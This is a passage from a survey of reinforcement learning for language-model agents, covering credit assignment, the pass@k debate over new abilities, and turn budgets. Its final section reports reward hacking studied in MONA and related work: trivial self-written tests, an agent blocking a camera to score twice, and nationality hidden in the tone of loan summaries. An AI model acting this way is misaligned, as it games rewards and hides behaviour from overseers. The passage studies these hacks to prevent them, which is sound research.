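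GACA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld and 81.0% on WebShop with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 98.2% and 83.6% with the 7-billion-parameter model. The following runs on ALFWorld with the smaller model show what the mixing contributed:

| Weight λ on the step advantage | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 (episode only) | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% |
| 0.75 | 92.4% |
| 1 (step only) | 84.6% |
| Adaptive | 96.9% |
| Adaptive, but shuffled among the steps of each episode | 88.5% |

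Using both kinds of credit improved results by at least six points. The evidence for adapting the mixture is weaker. GACA's reported figures come from one trained model in each setting, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team chose the checkpoint that scored highest on the same 128 tasks used for the reported result. GiGPO's success rate in that setting had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points across training runs, about as large as the adaptive version's lead over a fixed mixture. The shuffled version also did worse than a fixed weight of 0.75, which is nearly the same as its average weight, so random variation in the weights itself seems to hurt performance.

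Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. GiGPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 86% on ALFWorld in its original paper, 91% in the figures quoted for RELACE and 93% in a later set quoted for GACA. The later set used updated training code and a longer record of past steps in the prompt. These changes moved GiGPO's score by more than most of the newer methods are reported to add. ALFWorld scores are also now close to 100%, which leaves little room to tell the methods apart.

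### When one step is enough

Some tasks with many turns hardly need long-horizon credit. A programmer who submits a faulty program can read the error message and submit a correct one, and the first attempt does no lasting damage. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, build on this idea, which they call one-step recoverability. Formally, if each turn can earn a reward between 0 and 1, a task is one-step recoverable when

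−1 ≤ Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) ≤ 0

for every situation and action, where the star means that an ideal policy takes over afterwards. A single bad action then costs at most one turn's worth of reward.

The inequality alone is a weak condition on a task with one final score between 0 and 1, because no action can lose more than 1 even if it makes success impossible. The argument for coding relies on the stronger assumption that the ideal policy could write a perfect program at the next turn, whatever came before. An action's advantage is then its own reward minus the best reward available at that turn, so choosing the best program at each turn is also the best long-term plan.

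COBALT uses this to turn a multi-turn problem into a contextual bandit:

1. A reference model makes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to three programs per attempt. After each program, it sees one failed test.
2. The developers keep attempts that include at least one correct program and remove problems that are too easy.
3. They cut the attempts into partial histories, each ending just before a new program.
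4. The policy writes one program for each history, and GRPO rewards it for the share of hidden tests that the program passes.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, COBALT raised the success rate after eight revisions from 22.7% to 31.7% for an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, and from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single programs had already brought the two models to 27.7% and 34.7%, so training on partial histories accounts for about four points of each gain. After three revisions, Qwen3-8B trained with COBALT scored 34.9%, while two methods that train on full multi-turn episodes had published results of 30.5% and 33.1%. Chen and colleagues caution that the training data and settings differed, so the comparison shows only that single-step training can be competitive.

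Training on logged histories reintroduces covariate shift, because the reference model wrote the earlier programs. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most proportional to T√η, where T is the number of turns and η limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The guarantee weakens as episodes get longer or the policy is allowed to move further from the reference model.

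Many agent tasks are not one-step recoverable, because an agent cannot take back an email, a payment or a deleted file by writing a better response at the next turn. Chen and colleagues also exclude cases where the history contains too little information, misleading feedback or a basic misunderstanding of the problem. COBALT raised success only from 2.1% to 7.9% on problems where fewer than a quarter of the reference model's attempts ever produced a correct program, compared with 30.1% to 57.4% on problems where a quarter to a half did.

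Gathering information is another exception. A program that only prints intermediate values fails every hidden test, but its output might reveal the bug. COBALT would penalize the program, just as labels on single responses penalize a clarifying question. In Twenty Questions, nearly every useful action gathers information.

Training on immediate feedback can also make a policy rely too much on that feedback. When Chen and colleagues inserted wrong tests, Qwen3-8B changed its program to fit them in 229 turns before training and 855 after. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data reduced the number of such turns to 85.

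### When the final score is a preference

Most of the work on credit assignment for agents uses verifiable rewards. For example, a simulator checks whether an egg is on the table, or hidden tests check a program. RLHF matters most for tasks that have no such check, such as writing a research report or planning a holiday. The final score for these tasks would come from people or a reward model.

Wang and Ammanabrolu measured how much a weaker score can hurt performance. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on software repairs from SWE-Gym and changed only the source of the reward.

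| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| No training | 4.0% |
| 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of real tests passed | 22% |
| Tests written by a small reward model | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

The models' tests gave more useful feedback than an all-or-nothing check but much less than the real tests did. The evaluation used only 25 repairs and measured the share of tests passed, which favours the reward based on that share. It also tested judges that write code, not human preferences, so it shows only that the quality of the score can matter as much as how training divides it across actions.

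Better credit assignment cannot correct a mistaken score. If a reward model overrates reports with many citations, retrying each turn from its restored state would correctly show that adding citations raises the score.

Several estimators also need a score of zero to mean failure, but reward-model scores may not follow this convention. Suppose a reward model gives the successful WebShop attempt a score of −1 and the failed one −3. With GiGPO's discount of 0.9, opening the right item in the successful attempt gets a return of −0.90 and opening the wrong one gets −0.73. The wrong click ranks higher because it is further from the negative final score, which is therefore discounted more. Removing the discount prevents this reversal but gives both clicks the same return. RELACE and Self-Credit also need a rule for which attempts count as successes. A turn-level critic like ArCHer's is easier to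 adapt because it can predict any number.

Human labels are expensive for episodes this long. An episode of 131,000 tokens is roughly 100,000 words, which would take an annotator about seven hours to read, and each comparison requires reading two. Annotators would probably judge only the finished product and miss a wrong lookup that isn't visible in it. Some turns can be checked automatically even when the whole task cannot. Zhang describes a method that uses a program to check results such as database queries and a language model to judge plans and messages. Combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone.

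If a reward model replaces the hidden tests, COBALT amounts to training only the last response to a logged conversation, which is a common shortcut. This shortcut is reasonable when one-step recoverability holds. For example, a user who dislikes a rewritten paragraph can ask for another and lose little. But a user who books the wrong flight on the policy's advice may not be able to undo the booking, and a score for the next response would not include that loss.

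## What policies gain from short and long episodes

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a policy samples. Some researchers conclude that training on single responses makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do, but adds no new abilities. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically, so researchers can count the problems a model solves before and after training. They call the model before reinforcement learning the base model, even if developers have already fine-tuned it.

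*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute by comparing trained and base models on pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. Trained models succeeded more often on a single attempt, but the base models caught up given more attempts, and training often shrank the range of problems a model could solve. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six training algorithms gave similar results, all well short of what the base models could achieve over many attempts. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did add new ways of reasoning.

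### What many attempts can reveal

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k on a test is the average of this quantity over its problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that the average can hide opposite changes on different problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the chance of solving each like this:

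| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 10% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model scores much higher on pass@1 and much lower on pass@256, but it still solves the second problem about once in 1,000 attempts. A lower pass@256 shows that some solutions have become rarer, which is bad for exploration, but not that the model can no longer produce them.

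Repeated failures cannot prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible response some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution that fits within its length limit. A claim that a problem is beyond a model therefore has to specify the number of attempts. After 128 straight failures, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is still about 3/128, or 2.3%. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts.

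A large k also makes it more likely that at least one attempt is correct by luck. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing over that range would produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on 23% of problems. One correct answer among hundreds of attempts is therefore weak evidence that the model reasoned its way to it.

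### A few borrowed tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where in a response the improvement arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt success on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated responses using the base and trained models together. At each position, if both models had the same most likely next token, the base model sampled the next token as usual. Otherwise, their program inserted the trained model's most likely token.

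The program borrowed about 4% of all tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). The table shows the results of simpler changes to the base model.

| Change to the base model | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Always start with "Alright", as the trained model does | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same start, then the base model's own likeliest token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
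| The trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.3% | 40.0% |

One opening word accounts for about a third of the gain, which supports the view that the base model already had much of the ability. The later choices are harder to imitate. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to copy how the trained model pauses to check its work, cut the base model's success to 4.5%. Shifting more of the base model's probability onto its likelier responses also brought no consistent gain on AIME.

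The joint responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, compared with 3,200 for the base model alone, so 4% amounts to about 250 borrowed tokens per response. The base model continues from the text that includes these tokens, so an early one can redirect everything after it. In a sample of successful responses, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and many of those may have made no difference. The result fits the earlier argument that a few decisions determine the outcome of a long response, but it doesn't identify those decisions.

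With more attempts, the trained model's lead over the base model disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would predict. In a separate run with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model 61.6%. The joint method solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not quite over the base model. Choosing one model at random for each whole response, in proportions that matched the joint method's pass@1, solved only 61.5%.

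Training had therefore produced useful choices that did not show up in the trained model's own pass@256. It had also made the model's output less varied, which may explain the difference, but the experiment does not establish that. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not show that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model. The joint method is a new policy that has to run both models at every token.

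### Formatting first, reasoning later

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They fitted a single autoencoder to the base model and all its training checkpoints together, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout training.

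In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the features that grew most responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem weakened. The team also graded answers both strictly, accepting only right answers inside the markers the reward required, and leniently, accepting any right answer.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy |
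|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Base model with the growing features switched on | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| After short training | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Most of the early gain came from presenting answers in the required form. Strengthening the same features directly, without training, had about the same effect.

The team also tested 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with its likeliest answer before training but got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so training had increased the frequency of solutions the model could already produce. But the base model solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts on average, so the test provides little evidence about problems on which it almost always fails.

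Training for longer improved mathematical performance. Progress had levelled off because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was falling on a schedule. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. About 86% of the growth in features took place in the first 50 steps, whereas reasoning improved gradually. Researchers who stop training early could therefore find little change except in formatting.

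Examples in the prompt can also bring out existing ability, especially on easier tasks. On school-level problems, a few worked examples raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500 test, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%.

### Curricula with a little outside help

Ordinary training learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt in the group fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built their method around these problems. Each of three rounds has the same steps:

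1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which sorts the problems by how many attempts a first success takes.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 10 problems that the model rarely solves and 10 that lie just beyond its reach, and the model learns from them by supervised fine-tuning.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but also enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

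Across five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before.

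This is evidence against a fixed ceiling on the whole training process, but not against one on reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues had found that a teacher's solutions can add new reasoning, and Cai and colleagues' main comparison has no version that uses the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. Some of Cai and colleagues' starting scores also look too low. Their Qwen3-8B solved 20% of MATH-500 problems on one attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. If a length limit or an answer format lowered the starting scores, part of the gain may have come from fixing that rather than from better mathematics.

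### Old skills in longer chains

Reinforcement learning could also help a model solve more problems, without outside help, by making each step of a long solution more reliable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem with five independent steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 17%.

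Before training, this model would have a 73% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row, so a researcher would probably call the problem unsolvable for it. With 1,000 attempts, it would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether training has added an ability or made an existing one reliable therefore depends here on how many attempts the researcher allows. Either way, the change is large for a user who needs an answer in a few attempts.

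To test the idea, Wang and colleagues invented algebraic systems that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the solved tasks was 60%. After training, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations that they had previously done well, because the objective is average performance over all tasks, which can improve even when performance on some tasks falls.

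Other experiments on combining skills had different results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. The models mastered both but usually failed on problems that required them together. The results may differ because a chain of operations shows which step comes next, while a problem that mixes two skills requires the model to work out how to combine them.

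*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended chains from two parts to between three and five, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, training on the longer chains didn't help, even though the model had all the separate skills. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. One possible explanation is passive exploration, since a model that almost never chains steps correctly is almost never rewarded for doing so.

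The results are clearer for training on combined problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the answer to one problem became part of the next, and the model had to solve both in one response. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these two-part problems reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills they require, but that training on those skills alone may not be enough for the combined tasks.

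*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and build expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones. Pass@k would not show this pattern because it measures only whether an answer is right.

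### A second attempt

All these methods end the episode after one response. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) instead drew a number of allowed attempts, from one to five, for each mathematics problem. After a wrong answer, they told the model that it was wrong and how many attempts remained. A correct answer earned +1 on any attempt, a wrong answer in the right format earned −0.5, and anything else earned −1.

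Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with PPO on 8,000 problems, and a second copy was trained with only one attempt per problem. The table gives average accuracy over five tests.

| Training | One attempt allowed | Two attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 42.3% | 43.2% |
| One to five attempts per problem | 45.6% | 52.5% |

The model trained on single attempts hardly benefited from being told that it was wrong. The model trained on longer episodes gained seven points from a second attempt and reached 53.8% with four. The longer episodes thus taught it how to change an answer after a failure, which single-attempt episodes could not reward.

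The evidence for better first attempts is weaker. The multi-attempt model did better on AIME and another competition but worse on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The experiment also doesn't compare revising an answer with starting over. An independent attempt might have helped the single-attempt model more than being told its answer was wrong with the failed solution still in its context.

### More attempts or more turns

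Extra attempts cannot always replace extra turns. An agent that has to find the nationality of a film's director must first search for the director's name and then use that name in a second search. If it may search only once per attempt, repeating the attempt doesn't help, unless it already knows part of the answer. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure two quantities together:

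pass@(k, T) = the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with at most T turns in each

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that require searches, once with GRPO and once by supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same questions. For each kind of problem, the table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts of up to five turns.

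| Problems | Base model | Fine-tuned on examples | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do on tasks whose steps depend on earlier ones. On these tasks, the trained agents' lead over the base model grew with more attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that in mathematics the lead disappeared. Training changed how the agents used search results more than how they searched.

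This conclusion rests on a small number of problems. The GRPO model and the base model differed on six dependent-search problems, of which GRPO solved five. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which was not part of the training, the two models also differed on six problems, and each solved three. The evidence for GRPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning is stronger. Those two models differed on ten dependent-search problems, of which GRPO solved nine, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

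In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four multi-turn tasks: writing programs with test feedback, calling software tools, querying databases and crossing a grid with holes in the game FrozenLake. The trained models kept their lead over the base models on every task with up to 128 attempts. This result held for the training algorithms GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, for two other model families, and for a more realistic test of work in a computer terminal.

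### Recovering from mistakes

Zhu and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that training improved the agent's decisions at every turn. They placed the base model and the GRPO-trained model in identical situations, taken equally from both models' episodes, and sampled 16 actions from each model. They graded each action by its exact value under ideal play in FrozenLake, where this can be calculated, and by unit tests in the programming task.

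| Situation | Measure | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any point in an episode | Trained model's actions better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Just after an error | Trained model's actions better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Just after an error | Base model goes on to succeed | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Just after an error | Trained model goes on to succeed | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model's single actions were slightly worse on average than the base model's, but they were better after errors and late in an episode. During training on programming tasks, success over whole episodes rose by 0.33 while the quality of single programs fell by 0.10, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

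The team created the errors artificially, by making a random bad move or having a smaller model damage a program, so they may differ from the mistakes that agents make themselves. But the result also held for 191 failed tool calls from real episodes. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model better at stringing together actions that were already plausible. On the terminal tasks, the base model assigned the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own. But the trained model's whole episodes were far more likely under the trained model than under the base model, because small differences multiply over many actions. This doesn't prove that the base model would almost never succeed, because it might reach the same result with different wording or a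 different sequence of actions.

A reward for eventual success helps explain why first moves did not improve. For example, two policies might write programs and see the test results after each attempt. The careful policy has a 60% chance of success on its first attempt, but only a 10% chance on each retry. The persistent policy has a 40% chance on every attempt.

| Tries allowed | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
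| Careful policy succeeds | 60% | 64% | 74% |
| Persistent policy succeeds | 40% | 64% | 92% |

Training with five tries favours the persistent policy, although its first programs are worse than the careful policy's. If the developer then allowed only one try, the careful policy would have been the better choice.

### Training with short budgets

Zhu and colleagues found the same dependence on the turn budget in real agents. Their remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the algorithm and the reward but varies the number of turns. For each task, it draws a limit between 10% and 100% of the usual one, and an agent that runs out of turns gets a reward of zero. A tight limit makes early decisions matter more, while a generous one leaves enough turns to practise recovering from mistakes. Because the prompt states the limit, the policy can learn to be more careful when it has few turns and to keep trying when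 it has many.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, given either a quarter of the usual number of turns or the full number.

| Task and usual limit | Turns allowed | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | Quarter | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | All | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming, 10 turns | Quarter | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
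| | All | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tool calls, 24 turns | Quarter | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | All | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries, 10 turns | Quarter | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | All | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, ordinary GRPO lost its whole advantage over the base model. Impossible tasks do not explain the loss, because although some FrozenLake and tool-call tasks can't be solved in so few turns, an agent can solve any of the programming and database tasks with a single correct submission. BudgetMix beat full-budget training by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns and 1.3 points with all of them, across both model sizes and three algorithms. It also prevented the decline in the quality of single actions.

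Some advantage at short limits is expected, because BudgetMix trains policies under short limits and ordinary training never does. The more useful finding is that this training did not reduce success with the full budget.

Assigning credit to single turns more accurately was a less reliable remedy. In FrozenLake, exact action values and GiGPO both kept performance steadier when turns were short. On tool calls, where exact values are unavailable, GiGPO and PPO did about as badly as GRPO under tight limits. Zhu and colleagues also had a strong language model grade each action, but the grades did not help consistently across tasks.

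They warn that relying on retries is risky when an agent handles payments or databases, where some actions are irreversible. An agent that refunds the wrong customer may be good at noticing the mistake, but by then the money has gone. BudgetMix makes turns scarce, but it gives no extra penalty for actions that do lasting harm, so a developer would have to add that penalty to the reward.

### From checked answers to preferences

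Nearly all these results come from training with verifiable rewards, and most come from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They may not hold for preference training or for much larger models. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) give one reason to expect some of them to carry over to preference training. They argue in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that RLHF and training with verifiable rewards differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm's structure. In both, the policy learns only from responses it samples.

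What the reward means still matters for the pass@k dispute. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, but a researcher would have to decide what counts as success for a letter of condolence. The nearest equivalent to pass@k for such a task is to have a reward model pick the best of many responses. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, this method improved reasoning more than PPO training did. As the number of responses grows, however, the highest score may increasingly reflect the reward model's mistakes.

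Because reward-model scores rarely tie, a policy can also learn from eight poor responses by becoming more likely to write the least bad one. With a pass-or-fail check, all eight would fail and the policy would learn nothing. If the reward model ranks poor responses correctly, the policy might gradually improve towards responses it can't yet write.

Recovery may be harder to learn from people than from a checker. Chung and colleagues' model always got feedback when its answer was wrong, but a dissatisfied user may leave without saying anything. The REFUEL experiment, which used a reward model and a simulated user, offers a partial comparison. The policy trained on whole conversations did worse at the first turn, but better at the fifth, than one trained only on the last response to logged conversations. This resembles the weaker openings and stronger later turns of Zhu and colleagues' agents.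 But a policy that wrote the earlier turns itself and was still trained only on the last response was just as weak at the first turn, so the longer horizon probably didn't cause that weakness.

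## The case for and against training on longer consequences

Training on long episodes can teach a policy to recover from mistakes and ask useful questions. But it can also reinforce every action that led to a reward, including those that misled the evaluator. Researchers therefore disagree about how far into the future training should count an action's consequences.

### What judging in advance leaves out

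In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a broad case for longer horizons. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether a response is good without seeing its effects, but not to human feedback in general. An expert who rates a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was dry is measuring a consequence.

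Advocates of training on longer consequences argue that judging actions before their results are known limits performance, because a policy cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Raters can also miss the value of a step that has no immediate benefit, or even does some harm, but contributes to later success. Assistants trained in short episodes aim only for results within the current exchange and carry little over to the next.

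Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience that lasts months or years, with rewards from the environment. If a user asks for help learning Spanish, a neural network could turn that goal into a reward based on exam results. The user's satisfaction would help correct the reward, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

They want to revive four tools that they think work on language models has bypassed:

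- Value functions would estimate future reward from a stream that has not ended, so a tutor could learn before the exam.
- Exploration methods would look for behaviour very different from what people do.
- World models would predict the effects of an action, such as how a student would respond to a month of listening exercises.
- Temporal abstraction would let an agent treat a long stretch of work, such as teaching the past tense, as one decision.

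RLHF did not abandon value functions entirely, since PPO trains one, but that function usually looks no further than the end of a response.

The evidence for this programme comes mostly from tasks with exact rewards. AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning agents did not move from such closed problems to open-ended ones with ill-defined rewards. Exam results are also an imperfect measure, because a tutor could raise them by drilling past papers. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward when people show concern, which works only if people notice the problem. They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

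### Plans that fool the evaluator

The safety case against long horizons concerns problems that nobody notices. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, in which getting the high reward requires at least two actions. They expect multi-step hacking to be harder to detect, because early actions can corrupt the evaluation of later ones and a long sequence can lead to situations that people don't understand.

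One of their test environments has a Gemini model write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earns a reward for passing those tests. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but is not asked whether they cover the whole problem. The tests' own score counts for a tenth as much as the program's. With invented scores, the incentive looks like this:

| Tests | Score for the tests | Tests the program passes | Total reward |
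|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.95 | 60% | 0.695 |
| Trivial | 0.90 | 100% | 1.090 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the trivial tests for the easy success that follows, so the policy learns to write them. In the experiment, the policy earned a high training reward this way, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes that credit. For action a in situation s, ordinary training maximizes

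r(s, a) + E[ all later rewards, possibly discounted ]

while MONA maximizes

r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The approval, r_A, is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without observing what the action led to. The update includes the immediate reward and the forecast but excludes every reward the policy earns later. In the example, the score for the tests serves as the approval. The update for the first step compares 0.095 with 0.090 and favours the thorough tests.

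A policy trained this way can still carry out long plans, because an overseer can approve a first step that makes sense only as part of a longer plan. But it gets no credit for a step that makes a later score easier to earn unless the overseer can see why the step is useful. In the experiment, the policy trained with MONA earned less training reward than the one trained the ordinary way, but it wrote programs that did better on the separate tests.

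In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, podcast host Daniel Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's creators, what would happen if trivial and thorough tests scored equally. Lindner said training would then not push the policy away from trivial tests, although he expected the model not to start with them. He thought the scoring model had in practice preferred more comprehensive tests, despite its instructions. MONA therefore relies on an overseer who at least slightly prefers the honest step.

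It also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. For example, the program could list the expected answer to each test, which the team discouraged with a separate penalty for long programs.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, provides the clearest numbers. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each move. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in a second box. Blocking the camera earns no points, but an agent that pushes in two boxes scores at least 1.5 points, even if it uses all 50 moves.

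Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports how often agents trained with PPO did each thing:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use MONA's own released data, so they are not an independent replication. The exact approval was also unrealistically good, because it was calculated from a policy that already did the task as intended.

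For the last row, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference as the approval. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Its lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely completes the task may not have learned enough to cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many future steps each update took into account. Longer horizons made hacking more likely. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. A developer who could not recognize the hack would have trouble telling which horizons those were.

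### When consequences return through the approval

A short-horizon update is not enough if the approval depends on outcomes. In another environment, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision in the data, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training, but not MONA, taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

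The team then replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulated outcome. After each summary, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the team used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The hidden signals returned because they influenced the frozen model's decision and the summary received credit for it.

This result matters for CollabLLM and IterPO, which train on one response at a time but label each by its later effects. The argument for MONA implies that both can reward a response for setting up a later hack. Ordinary RLHF is closer to MONA, because raters usually judge a response without seeing what follows. In a follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, the MONA team makes this comparison and considers such training safer than reinforcement learning on final outcomes. The team therefore wants to keep the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind.

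Exploration affects which hacks a policy finds. In one loan experiment, the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid that information in its tone. The follow-up post suggests that earlier safety training had made open mentions so rare that reinforcement learning found the use of tone more easily. In early versions of the programming environment, the starting model tried to cheat so rarely that ordinary training was safe too. Better exploration could therefore uncover more hacks as well as more good strategies.

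Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have had little reason to approve it, so MONA would probably not have learned it.

MONA sacrifices less performance than pure imitation does. If the approval equals the value function of an expert's policy, MONA's policy does at least as well as the expert, by the same policy-improvement result that supports IterPO. In 2025 the MONA team nevertheless advised developers not to use the method on current systems and to rely on better monitoring first. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

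### Longer conversations with the same reward model

MONA's environments were built to contain a multi-step hack. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studies hacking in a more ordinary setting, where a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as a counsellor. The reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In an independent test, MindEval, a language model rated simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6.

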